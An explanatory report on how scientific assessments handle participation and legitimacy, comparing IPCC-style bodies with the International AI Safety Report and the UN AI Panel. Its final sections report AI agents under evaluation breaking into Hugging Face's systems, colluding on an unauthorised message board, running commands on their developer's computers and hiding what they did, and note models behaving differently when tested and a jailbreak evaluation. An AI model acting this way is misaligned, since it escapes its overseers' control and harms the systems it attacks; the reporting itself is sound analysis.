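The story does not establish that wide participation made the report less accurate. It shows that wide membership did not win over everyone who took part, and it suggests two ways in which accuracy may have suffered. First, the companies had a strong motive to look for mistakes in the passages on modified crops, and perhaps nobody else looked as hard after they left. Second, cancelling the models removed some numbers that might have been wrong, but it also lost the comparison. Publishing the assumptions would have kept the comparison and met the complaint about transparency. To find out whether the report was inaccurate, someone would have to compare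 its specific claims, such as those about crop yields, with later evidence.

### The acid rain model

Negotiators in the European air pollution talks used a computer model of acid rain called RAINS (Regional Air Pollution Information and Simulation), which had a much easier reception. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which built the model near Vienna, had members from both sides of the Cold War.

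RAINS combined each country's emissions and the cost of reducing them with calculations of where the wind would carry the pollution. It compared the resulting pollution with the critical load, the most an ecosystem can absorb without long-term damage. National centres mapped the critical loads in their own countries. The model could then find the cheapest set of cuts across Europe that would meet a given target.

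Governments chose the target. For the sulphur agreement of 1994, negotiators worked from the aim of closing 60 per cent of the gap between the pollution falling on an area and its critical load. If an area received 10 units and could absorb 4, the gap was 6, and the target was:

**10 − 0.6 × (10 − 4) = 6.4 units.**

A government that thought this too strict could argue for 50 per cent without disputing the chemistry. One that doubted the figures for its own forests could correct them with its own measurements. Cash and colleagues would call such a model a "boundary object", something scientists and officials work on together and can each use for their own purposes.

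RAINS separated facts from values more clearly than IAASTD did, which probably helped. But it also addressed a narrower question, served an existing treaty and had fewer users, most of them government officials and scientists. IAASTD could not have copied RAINS just by building a better model, because its members did not agree on a target.

Acceptance did not prove that RAINS was accurate either. A government that supplies its own figures can skew them in its favour, and other governments may not object if they are doing the same. But a network of monitoring stations measured the pollution that arrived, so scientists could check at least part of the model independently.

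### Does this give critics a veto?

If an assessment counts only when every important audience considers it legitimate, a government that dislikes a finding can block it by calling the process unfair, without identifying a single error. This is a serious objection to making perceived legitimacy a condition, and the problem gets worse as more people take part.

If each of 100 governments had only a 1 per cent chance of blocking a given sentence, and they decided independently, the sentence would survive with probability:

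**0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.**

Real delegates bargain and compromise, so the IPCC does not lose two-thirds of its sentences. But the threat of a veto can affect the text before any delegate uses one. De Pryck reports that authors sometimes censor themselves when they expect a dispute, and that oil-producing countries have opposed the words "fossil fuel" even in the outline of a report.

People who dislike a finding may still have a good reason to object. In the dispute over the value of a life, Michael Grubb, an IPCC author, later wrote that many of his colleagues thought the governments were "basically right". He accepted that valuing lives by income could make sense when a government compared its own projects, but not when some countries were harming others. If the rules had let the economists ignore the vetoing governments, they would have protected a weak argument. Assessors therefore need a way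 to hear objections without letting the objectors remove the finding.

One way is to record dissent. Under the IPCC's principles, if governments cannot reach consensus on a report, their differing views must be explained and, on request, recorded. Scientific disagreements go in the report, and policy disagreements go in the record of the meeting. After governments approved the 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, the United States had the record state that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. The findings stayed in the report, and the US reservations were visible to everyone. But governments dislike being named as dissenters in the summary, and Borie and colleagues note that nobody has used the IPCC's provision for formal minority reports.

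Another is to separate the choice of questions from the analysis, as the US National Assessment of climate change did. Governments and affected groups have their say on the questions before anyone knows the results, so they have less opportunity to shape the questions to get the answers they want. This works less well when they can guess the answers. An oil exporter, for example, can predict that it will dislike a chapter on fossil fuels. Critics also need some way to object later, as in the hospital example.

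Assessors can also publish their reasons for rejecting comments. Anyone could then judge a complaint like Syngenta's by reading the company's comments next to the authors' replies. Critics whose good points were ignored can show it, and other critics have less to complain about. Publishing comments also lets researchers look for patterns across replies, as Crippa and Bayer did. However, it takes a lot of work, and authors can reply politely without answering the criticism well.

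None of these measures stops governments from deleting a sentence from the summary when they all agree. The best protection is that the authors control the chapters, so the evidence stays available there even when the summary leaves it out. De Pryck mentions proposals to give the chapters and technical summaries more prominence, because governments are less likely to have toned them down.

### Evidence on accuracy

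Most research on assessments is about whether people accepted or used them. Judging their accuracy requires knowing how things turned out, which is possible in a few cases. The Indian scientists who measured methane from rice fields, the inshore fishermen off Newfoundland and the fishers of Siribinha all proved right, and all had direct observations that the official experts lacked.

These cases show that participation can correct serious errors, but not how often it does. Researchers are more likely to write about a fisherman who was right than one who was wrong. Parents who blamed a vaccine for their children's autism had also observed their children directly, but an assessment that included their conclusion would have been less accurate.

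Some evidence suggests that the search for agreement makes assessments too cautious. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, leaving out the possibility that ice sheets would start to flow much faster. The climate scientist James Hansen considered such projections dangerously conservative. According to Borie and colleagues, he argued that the need for consensus had led IPCC authors to discount new and uncertain research on ice. Borie and colleagues also cite Brysse and colleagues (2013), who argued that IPCC projections had consistently erred "on the side of least drama".

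This may not be a reason to exclude governments or the public. Hansen blamed "scientific reticence", which could affect a closed group of scientists just as badly. What the participants have to agree on matters more. If everyone must accept a single estimate, each new member is another person who might object to an alarming one. But if the authors report the full range of credible estimates, a new member can widen the range without removing anyone else's figure. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in 2007 that governments now needed a full exploration of the uncertainty more than they needed consensus.

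The IPCC's published comments could support a more direct test. Researchers could take factual comments on an old draft, hide which government sent each one and whether the authors accepted it, and ask independent experts to judge the comments against what scientists have learned since. If the accepted comments usually turned out to be right, the review made the report more accurate. If comments from countries with many authors were accepted more often even when they were wrong, the pattern Crippa and Bayer found would be a source of error as well as unfairness.

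## How do the international AI panels choose members and handle evidence?

The two main international assessments of AI give governments and companies different roles. A team of researchers writes the International AI Safety Report, and governments nominate advisers who comment on the drafts. Governments appoint the 40 members of the UN AI Panel, who write its reports. In both cases the experts have the final say on the text, unlike at the IPCC and IPBES, where governments approve the summaries. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

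| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 33 researchers, led by the chair | 40 members, with help from UN staff |
| Governments | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members |
| AI companies | Comment on drafts | Employ some of the members |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal | UN staff, coordinated by the UN's digital office |
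| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Outside review | Two rounds before publication | None described so far |

### Why there are two bodies

In August 2024, before the UN panel existed, researchers convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued for two separate assessments. One would be a UN process that covered AI broadly and involved governments closely. The other would be an annual report on the risks of the most advanced AI, led by independent scientists. Governments are more willing to accept a report they helped shape, but their involvement slows the work, so a single body would struggle to do both jobs.

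The Safety Report has moved towards this division of labour. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limit the latest edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered, and say the narrower scope complements the UN panel's work. But the UN panel did not become the government-led process described in the 2024 proposal. It also reports every year, and governments take no part in its drafting. The two bodies therefore overlap more than they would have under the proposal.

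*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, a 2025 position paper, argued that existing bodies gather and summarise evidence but give AI researchers no way to form a consensus. It proposed that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, take on that role. A conference could reach far more researchers than a panel of 40. But many NeurIPS attendees work for AI companies, and few are teachers, nurses or labour economists, so their consensus would count for less on AI's effects in schools or hospitals.

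*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) advised governments on how to balance scientific rigour with political legitimacy while they were still negotiating the panel's form. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes governments' disagreement over that balance for the Council on Foreign Relations. Developing countries wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. There was wide agreement, though, on keeping the panel independent of large technology companies.

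The negotiators also changed the text on membership. The founding paragraph of a June draft (United Nations, 2025) did not mention geography. A later draft from the same month (United Nations, 2025) called for "balanced geographic representation", and the phrase stayed in the final resolution. Developing countries gained a stronger claim to seats but did not get the channel they had wanted.

### Who takes part

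According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, an open call for panel members in September and October 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The Inquirer reports that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The secretary-general then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

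The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the criteria. Members need outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, and the list had to balance regions and genders. The secretary-general had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. UN employees cannot serve, and no more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation.

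Thousands of different lists could have met these criteria. When the Assembly voted, an American delegate complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. The complaint has some merit, because an outsider cannot tell from the criteria why one well-qualified applicant got a seat and another did not, or how much a government's nomination helped. Ukraine supported the panel but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

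The UN panel has a wide spread of members. The 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa. Only the United States, China and Germany have two members each.

The Safety Report's geographical diversity is mostly among its advisers. Twenty-nine countries, including China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and three international organisations nominated them. These advisers gave only technical feedback. Nearly all of the report's 33 writers work in Europe or North America, and one exception is a researcher at Concordia AI in Beijing.

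The IPCC gained legitimacy from co-authors who sometimes contributed little. The Safety Report may have the opposite problem, with advisers who contribute a lot but add little legitimacy. An adviser from Nairobi could have greatly improved a chapter, but a reader in Kenya would still see authors listed from Oxford, Stanford and Cambridge.

The Safety Report has a good range of opinion, though. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could threaten human survival, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did.

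Several people work on both assessments. Besides Bengio, the UN panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Balaraman Ravindran, another UN panel member, is on the Safety Report's panel of government nominees, as is Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, also cites the Safety Report, for example on the "evidence dilemma", the idea that governments must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. A government that finds the same conclusion in both documents should not treat this as two independent confirmations, because bodies that share people and sources can also share mistakes.

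### Should AI company employees be members?

Oweke notes that four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Only two members are US nationals, so someone who checked for American influence by counting US nationals would miss at least two of the four.

The limit of two members per affiliation prevents one company from dominating the panel, but it does not limit the industry's total share. Ten companies with two employees each could fill half the seats.

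These people's knowledge is worth having because an assessment that includes nobody who has worked on notable AI models could easily misunderstand them. At the panel's launch, in a briefing transcribed by the United Nations, Ressa said that 91 per cent of such models in 2025 came from the private sector.

But a company can contribute knowledge without having an employee as an author. The Safety Report asked 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to comment on its draft, and none of its writers lists a developer of leading AI models as an employer. This is similar to the arrangement in the hospital example for the statistician who has shares in the developer. The UN panel could do something similar by having members recuse themselves from any passage about products made by their employer or its competitors. The panel has 40 members, so it could easily handle those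 passages without four of them.

### Who sets the agenda and the rules?

World leaders asked for the Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, but its writers now have "full discretion" over the content, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. Britain still has a prominent place, since its AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat and the Crown owns the copyright. Unlike the ozone assessments, the Safety Report has no sponsor that every country can regard as partly its own. Such a sponsor is the main thing the UN panel can offer instead.

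Governments decided more of the UN panel's work in advance. The resolution requires the panel to produce one summary report a year on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, to leave out military uses, and to avoid prescribing policy. It must present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other groups. It can also issue shorter thematic briefs on subjects it chooses.

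The members first met on 3 March 2026, only four months before the first Dialogue was due to open on 6 July. They held one three-day meeting in person and over 60 meetings online. Ressa said they wrote the report in about a month and a half. They called it preliminary, and the next annual report is due for the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

The resolution doesn't specify how the panel should select evidence, review drafts or settle disagreements, or who should decide this. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. At the IPCC and IPBES, member governments adopt the rules of procedure at a meeting of all members, but the UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the panel's rules themselves. The preliminary report describes how the panel worked but mentions no such rules. The panel does not seem to have published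 any since, nor a conflict-of-interest policy.

This gives the panel freedom to adapt, which is useful in its first year, but it may have to invent a rule during a dispute. For example, if a member objects to a finding about her employer, any rule the co-chairs make at that point about stepping aside will look like a judgment of her. They could make the same rule beforehand without offending anyone.

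Governments also keep some influence over the panel, although they cannot edit its reports. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms during a review of its digital policies that begins in 2027. Members serve for three years, and the panel depends on voluntary donations. The preliminary report says the panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". A member who wants the panel to survive might soften a finding that a powerful government would dislike. Nobody else would know, whereas at least the authors and delegates in the room know when governments cut a sentence from an IPCC summary.

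UN staff may also influence the panel. Oweke writes that governments wanted the secretariat to draw on many UN agencies, not to be given to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, because UN agencies compete for money and for control of AI policy. The office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO, and raises funds for the panel. It was also one of the three bodies that reviewed the candidates.

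The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the panel's findings need no UN approval. Three staff from the United Nations University helped edit and draft the preliminary report and answered to the panel on content. The report does not say whether its nine rapporteurs, who came from agencies such as UNESCO and ITU, also answered to the panel.

### How did the panel choose its priorities?

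At the launch, Bengio said the panel separates evidence from what people want because mixing the two distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example. The panel therefore leaves recommendations to the Global Dialogue.

This separation is sensible for recommendations, but the panel must still make value judgements when it decides what to cover. The preliminary report says it does not consider every opportunity and risk, but focuses on "some of the most pressing ones". Readers may disagree about which risks are pressing, as governments disagreed with the Global Biodiversity Assessment about modified organisms.

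Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, criticise the panel's report in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They argue that it emphasises advanced AI and catastrophic risk, covers the harms and inequalities of existing systems in much less depth, and so mirrors the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They also think it dwells on the weakness of untested rules when it could have built on laws already in force, such as the European Union's AI Act.

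The report's contents only partly support the first complaint. Of its eight main findings, one is about human rights, including children's rights, and three are about unequal access to AI and what countries need to benefit from it. It also describes some everyday harms in detail. For example, in Tigrinya, a language spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". But according to the UN's web page, the central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's capabilities, and the first thematic brief was about losing control of AI.

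Tucker and colleagues make a stronger criticism when they say that the panel does not explain how it selected and ranked its topics. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a topic is prominent because of the evidence or because of who took part. The Safety Report at least explains briefly that it concentrates on emerging risks because the evidence about them is thinnest, which gives critics a reason they can dispute.

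### Evidence from AI companies

Both bodies have to rely on companies for much of their evidence. As Ressa said at the launch, developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, while everyone else sees only what the developers choose to share. A company has obvious reasons to publish flattering test results and withhold embarrassing ones.

Tucker and colleagues point out that the preliminary report warns about developers assessing their own systems, but then relies on evidence from developers and people close to them. Their two examples are scores on standard tests and the finding that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling every few months.

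The second example is weaker than the first. That finding comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models but does not build them. METR needs access to the companies' models, so the critics' phrase "developer-adjacent" is a fair description, but it doesn't show that the measurement is biased. The preliminary report could have helped readers judge this by saying who paid for each important measurement and who controlled access to the system.

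The Safety Report puts an asterisk on some of its references, apparently to mark work from AI companies. In a table of AI systems, for example, the sources for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have one, and the source for Apertus, a model from Swiss universities, does not. Readers can quickly see which claims depend on a company's word. The asterisk does not correct for any bias in those sources, though, and they may still be the best evidence available.

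Both reports also describe a problem that labelling would not solve. AI models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and may behave differently as a result. Even an honest developer or an independent tester could therefore publish misleading results.

### How they report disagreement

The preliminary report says it represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". It also says the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement". The panel presumably meant "unanimous" rather than "unilateral".

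The panel's wording allows for a member who agrees with everything, but Tucker and colleagues misquote it as "no member endorses every point", which rules that out. Their criticism does not depend on the misquotation, though. The panel describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement among scientists, and a general statement about broad consensus does not show which points members disputed, or why.

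Ressa described the process differently at the launch. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and said it was the minimum that all the members agreed on. That would mean they agreed on every point, but according to the disclaimer, nobody expected them to. The disclaimer is more reliable because the panel approved it in writing. Her description may still be a fair account of how the discussions went, with the most disputed claims needing the most evidence and negotiation.

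A report that keeps only what everyone accepts can be less useful than one that shows the split. Suppose the panel's 40 members estimate the chance that a certain type of AI agent will cause a serious accident within a year. Twenty-five of them say 5 per cent and 15 say 40 per cent. A minister thinks that missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, so by the rule for inductive risk she should act if the chance is above 10 per cent. The average of the members' estimates is:

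**(25 × 5 + 15 × 40) / 40 ≈ 18 per cent.**

| What the report prints | What the minister learns |
|---|---|
| "At least 5 per cent" | The chance may be above or below her threshold |
| "About 18 per cent" | She should act, though most members think the chance is below her threshold |
| "25 members say 5 per cent and 15 say 40" | Her decision depends on which group is right |

Only the last version prompts her to ask why the two groups differ. The 15 may have seen test results that the others have not, or they may count more kinds of events as serious accidents.

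The preliminary report discloses considerable uncertainty but doesn't identify who holds which view. It lists seven areas in which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, productivity and the environment. It helpfully explains why productivity forecasts differ, instead of only stating that experts disagree. Economists make different assumptions about how widely people will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create.

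The Safety Report also identifies gaps in the evidence. For AI progress up to 2030, it uses four scenarios, ranging from stagnation to faster improvement, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The chair is responsible for the whole text, so the report's writers have less need to agree with one another than the UN panel's members do. The report says it does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, or even the chair's. This arrangement makes it easier to include an alarming or unpopular finding, but a writer who disagrees with the chair has no guaranteed way to say so in print.

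### Who checks the drafts?

The Safety Report goes through two rounds of review. Specialists outside the writing team comment on early drafts. The government nominees, the senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations then comment on a full draft. The writers use the comments "where appropriate". Unlike the IPCC, they do not promise to publish the comments or explain why they rejected any, so a company or campaign group would find it hard to prove that the writers had ignored a good point.

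At least five of the roughly 30 civil society organisations that reviewed the draft also employ one of its writers. They include the Alan Turing Institute in London and SaferAI, where one of the chapter leads works. Readers will give more weight to reviewers with no connection to the writers, though a colleague can be a severe critic.

In a United Nations press release, Gill said the facts in the UN panel's preliminary report were now "independently verified". The panel is independent of the UN, but it summarised existing research and describes no outside review of the report. It calls the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests that most of the consultation is still to come.

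The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI again worked quickly on its first thematic brief, released on 21 September 2026 as an "advance unedited version". The brief is about an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's press release says that the UN does not review or approve the findings, and it mentions no review by outside scientists. Oweke had noted in June that thematic briefs would get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

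The case for this speed is that a slower report might arrive too late to be useful. The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each assessment cycle, and IPBES takes about three. In February 2026, the Safety Report said that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. Seven months later, the panel found that three conditions for losing control had all been present in a real system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it.

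These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the two bodies define loss of control differently. In the Safety Report, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. For the panel, it means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. An incident that people manage to halt could meet the second definition without meeting the first. A journalist comparing the two documents might well report that the risk had jumped, when part of the change was in the definition. A reviewer who knew both texts could have asked the panel to explain the difference, and giving a few specialists a week to comment would have delayed the brief very little.

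### Interests and donors

Everyone who applied to join the UN panel had to declare any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their declarations up to date. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish the declarations, nor does it require members with a conflict to step aside. The Safety Report's list of contributors gives their employers, but not their shareholdings or grants.

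Tucker and colleagues describe how other scientific bodies handle experts' declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. At the IPCC, a standing committee reviews the declarations in confidence. The critics favour the most open approach for the UN panel, along with a committee that can tell members to stand aside.

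Tucker and colleagues also want to know more about the panel's funding. The resolution asked the UN to support the panel from existing resources and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to give more, provided their contributions were public. The preliminary report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry. It does not give the amounts, the conditions, or whether the contributions were in cash or in kind. Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that rich countries and technology money support a panel that warns about rich countries and technology firms having too much power. They propose a pooled fund, so that nobody could link one government's donation to a particular report.

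The critics say none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They also disclosed interests of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

A more serious accusation followed in September, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose work it assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, but no other outlet seems to have confirmed this. Officials might have admitted that donors' interests could affect the panel's work, or only that some members had declared interests, as the resolution requires. The type of financing also matters, because someone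 who owns shares in Anthropic gains if the company does well, while someone who once gave money to OpenAI as a charity may gain nothing.

The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and each has formally promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source. This protects against direct orders, but an employee can tell which findings would annoy her employer without being instructed. Naming the donors is better than hiding them, and it allowed Tucker and colleagues to ask their questions.

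The panel's strongest defence is its breadth, because one company or government would struggle to steer 40 people from 37 countries without some of them noticing and objecting. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Secretary-General António Guterres said that the panel would let all countries take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). Breadth protects the panel less well against an interest that many members share, such as the hope of future research money from the same few companies or foundations. Only individual declarations of interest would reveal that. The members have already written theirs, so the panel could publish them before its next annual report in May 2027.

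## Who has rejected outside assessments of AI, and on what grounds?

The United States has declined to support either of the two main international assessments of AI. It said it objected to the UN AI Panel because of who would make the assessment and because it questioned whether the UN should be involved. It gave no public reason for refusing to back the International AI Safety Report. Other governments have criticised the UN panel while continuing to support it. AI companies have often accepted outside evaluators' findings, at least when they had given the evaluators access.

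A critic can object to an assessment's maker, mandate, method or conclusion. A critic who objects to the mandate argues that the body should not be making the assessment, however well it does the work.

### The vote on the UN panel

On 12 February 2026, the UN General Assembly considered the secretary-general's list of 40 panel members, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

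The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected mainly to the mandate, calling the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In its statement, the US told the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Lovelace also objected to who would produce the assessments. She said that her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence (AP 2026), and she complained about how the UN had chosen the panel's members.

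She could not have objected to a finding, because the panel had not yet met. The United States had taken a similar position even earlier, in September 2025, before the panel had any members. American officials opposed putting AI under a central international authority, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. They may have guessed what the panel would say, but it had not yet said anything.

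Lovelace's argument that AI governance is "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" does not apply very well to the panel, which summarises evidence and may not prescribe policy. It applies better to the Global Dialogue, which the same resolution created to strengthen international governance of AI. A government that wants no international rules has a reason to resist an official account of the risks, because other governments could use that account to argue for rules. But no country forced a vote on the resolution in August 2025. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, India's ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), describes its terms as adopted by consensus.

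Her worry about authoritarian influence is easier to check. China has two members and Russia has one, Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation and ethics. The United States also has two, both academics who have worked at American universities. The three members from China and Russia cannot control a panel of 40, though a government can sometimes influence people who are not its citizens.

Ukraine objected to only one member of the panel, Neznamov. Its delegate said his close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, raised a potential conflict of interest. Russia's invasion gave Ukraine an obvious motive to oppose a Russian nominee, but its claim about the bank is specific enough for others to check. Ukraine supported the panel and joined a European Union statement welcoming it. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list at once, a country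 could not vote against one member without also voting against the other 39.

The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that spoke jointly with China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) asked for a transparent, inclusive and merit-based selection process and recognised the secretary-general's efforts to include every region. The bloc also wanted developing countries to have impartial scientific advice that they could use in their own policies. The 117 governments that voted in favour had seen no more findings than the United States had, so they too were judging the panel by who was on it and what it was for.

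### Criticism from supporters

The panel's co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June, shortly before they published their first report. In UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), 35 delegations speak, and the United States is not among them. Many of the speakers had criticisms or conditions:

- The European Union asked how the panel handled conflicts of interest, given its members' ties to technology companies and national research institutes, and how it would report scientific disagreements.
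- Britain asked whether the panel would publish its methods. In February it had already urged the members to agree on their procedures and make them public.
- India wanted "strict adherence" to the mandate, and did not want risks to become the sole focus of the work.
- Russia expected a politically neutral text that kept to non-military uses of AI.
- China hoped for recommendations that were "practical, effective, and actionable".

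The United States thought the panel's mandate went too far. China asked the panel to do more than its mandate allows, though Bengio had already told the delegates that the panel makes no recommendations.

Britain and the United States both criticized the panel's transparency, but Britain said it would be satisfied if the panel published its procedures, which the panel could do right away. The United States objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which suggests that it might accept a different one, but its argument about the UN's mandate would apply to any panel the UN set up.

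### The Safety Report

Earlier in February, the second International AI Safety Report had come out without American backing. The first edition, in 2025, had named the US Department of Commerce. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on earlier versions of the new edition but declined to sign the final one. The department did not answer a journalist who asked why.

This refusal is harder to interpret than the vote, because the Americans had read drafts and could have disliked them. They could hardly have objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate, since the UN does not run the Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues also state on the report's opening pages that it does not endorse any policy.

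The most likely explanation is a change of government. The first edition appeared in January 2025, within days of President Trump's return to office, so his predecessor's officials had presumably arranged the American contribution. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* describes what happened next. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". A month later, the government's standards agency told the scientists it worked with to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. In June, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

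The policy changed before the 2026 edition was written, so that edition's findings cannot have caused the change. The officials who declined to sign may still have disliked the report's subject. The United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, and the refusal may have been part of that wider withdrawal.

### The US position since then

The United States rejected some international texts on AI but endorsed the declaration from the India AI Impact Summit, also held in February 2026. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) takes this as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. The summit also focused more on spreading AI and using it for development than on safety.

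In June, six days after the panel's briefing, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented an alternative, the Declaration on AI Opportunity. *US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026) reports that he said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. This is a value judgement about priorities, so no finding by the panel could refute it.

The strongest rejection came from Trump, who told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. The panel had released its brief on the break-in at Hugging Face the day before. Trump added that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He also said the people now warning about AI were "the same people" who had said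 global warming would kill everyone within 12 years (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026).

*Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the heads of two American AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, were on their way to the UN to ask for the oversight Trump was rejecting.

Trump has since been more willing to discuss AI with China directly. Axios reported later in September that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel to deal with incidents. In November, after meeting President Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. This makes it less likely that fear of Chinese influence was the main reason for opposing the UN panel, on which China has only two members. However, the United States has no veto on the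 panel, whereas it can refuse anything it dislikes in direct talks.

### When one country tests another's models

A government can also assess a foreign company's models without permission if the company has released them. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When tested with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that it considered misleading.

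CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, and the American government wants other countries to buy American AI. Brookings notes that American officials promoted the country's chips, cloud services and models at the Indian summit. So DeepSeek would have good reason to be suspicious of CAISI's interests, much as India had reason to suspect a foreign estimate of its methane.

This suspicion matters more for some of the results than for others. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a laboratory in China or Brazil could repeat the jailbreak test and see whether it also gets about 94 per cent. If it did, CAISI's motives would no longer matter to that finding. Repeating the narratives test would settle less, because the result depends on which statements the tester counts as misleading. A Chinese tester could list American narratives instead and get the opposite ranking, so an objection to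 CAISI's list would raise a real question about its method.

### How companies respond

Companies have more control than governments over whether an outside assessment happens. A company that does not want one can often refuse access to its unreleased models and internal records, and then there is no finding to dispute. The published cases come mostly from companies that cooperated, so they probably make the industry look more receptive than it is.

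OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is one such case. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and disclosed that five agents had also run commands on its own research computers.

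The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew broader conclusions from the same incident. It thought the obvious lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. A company can accept every fact about the break-in and still reject this conclusion about training, which has much larger implications for how it builds its products. The phrase "warning shot" does not show whether OpenAI accepts the panel's conclusion.

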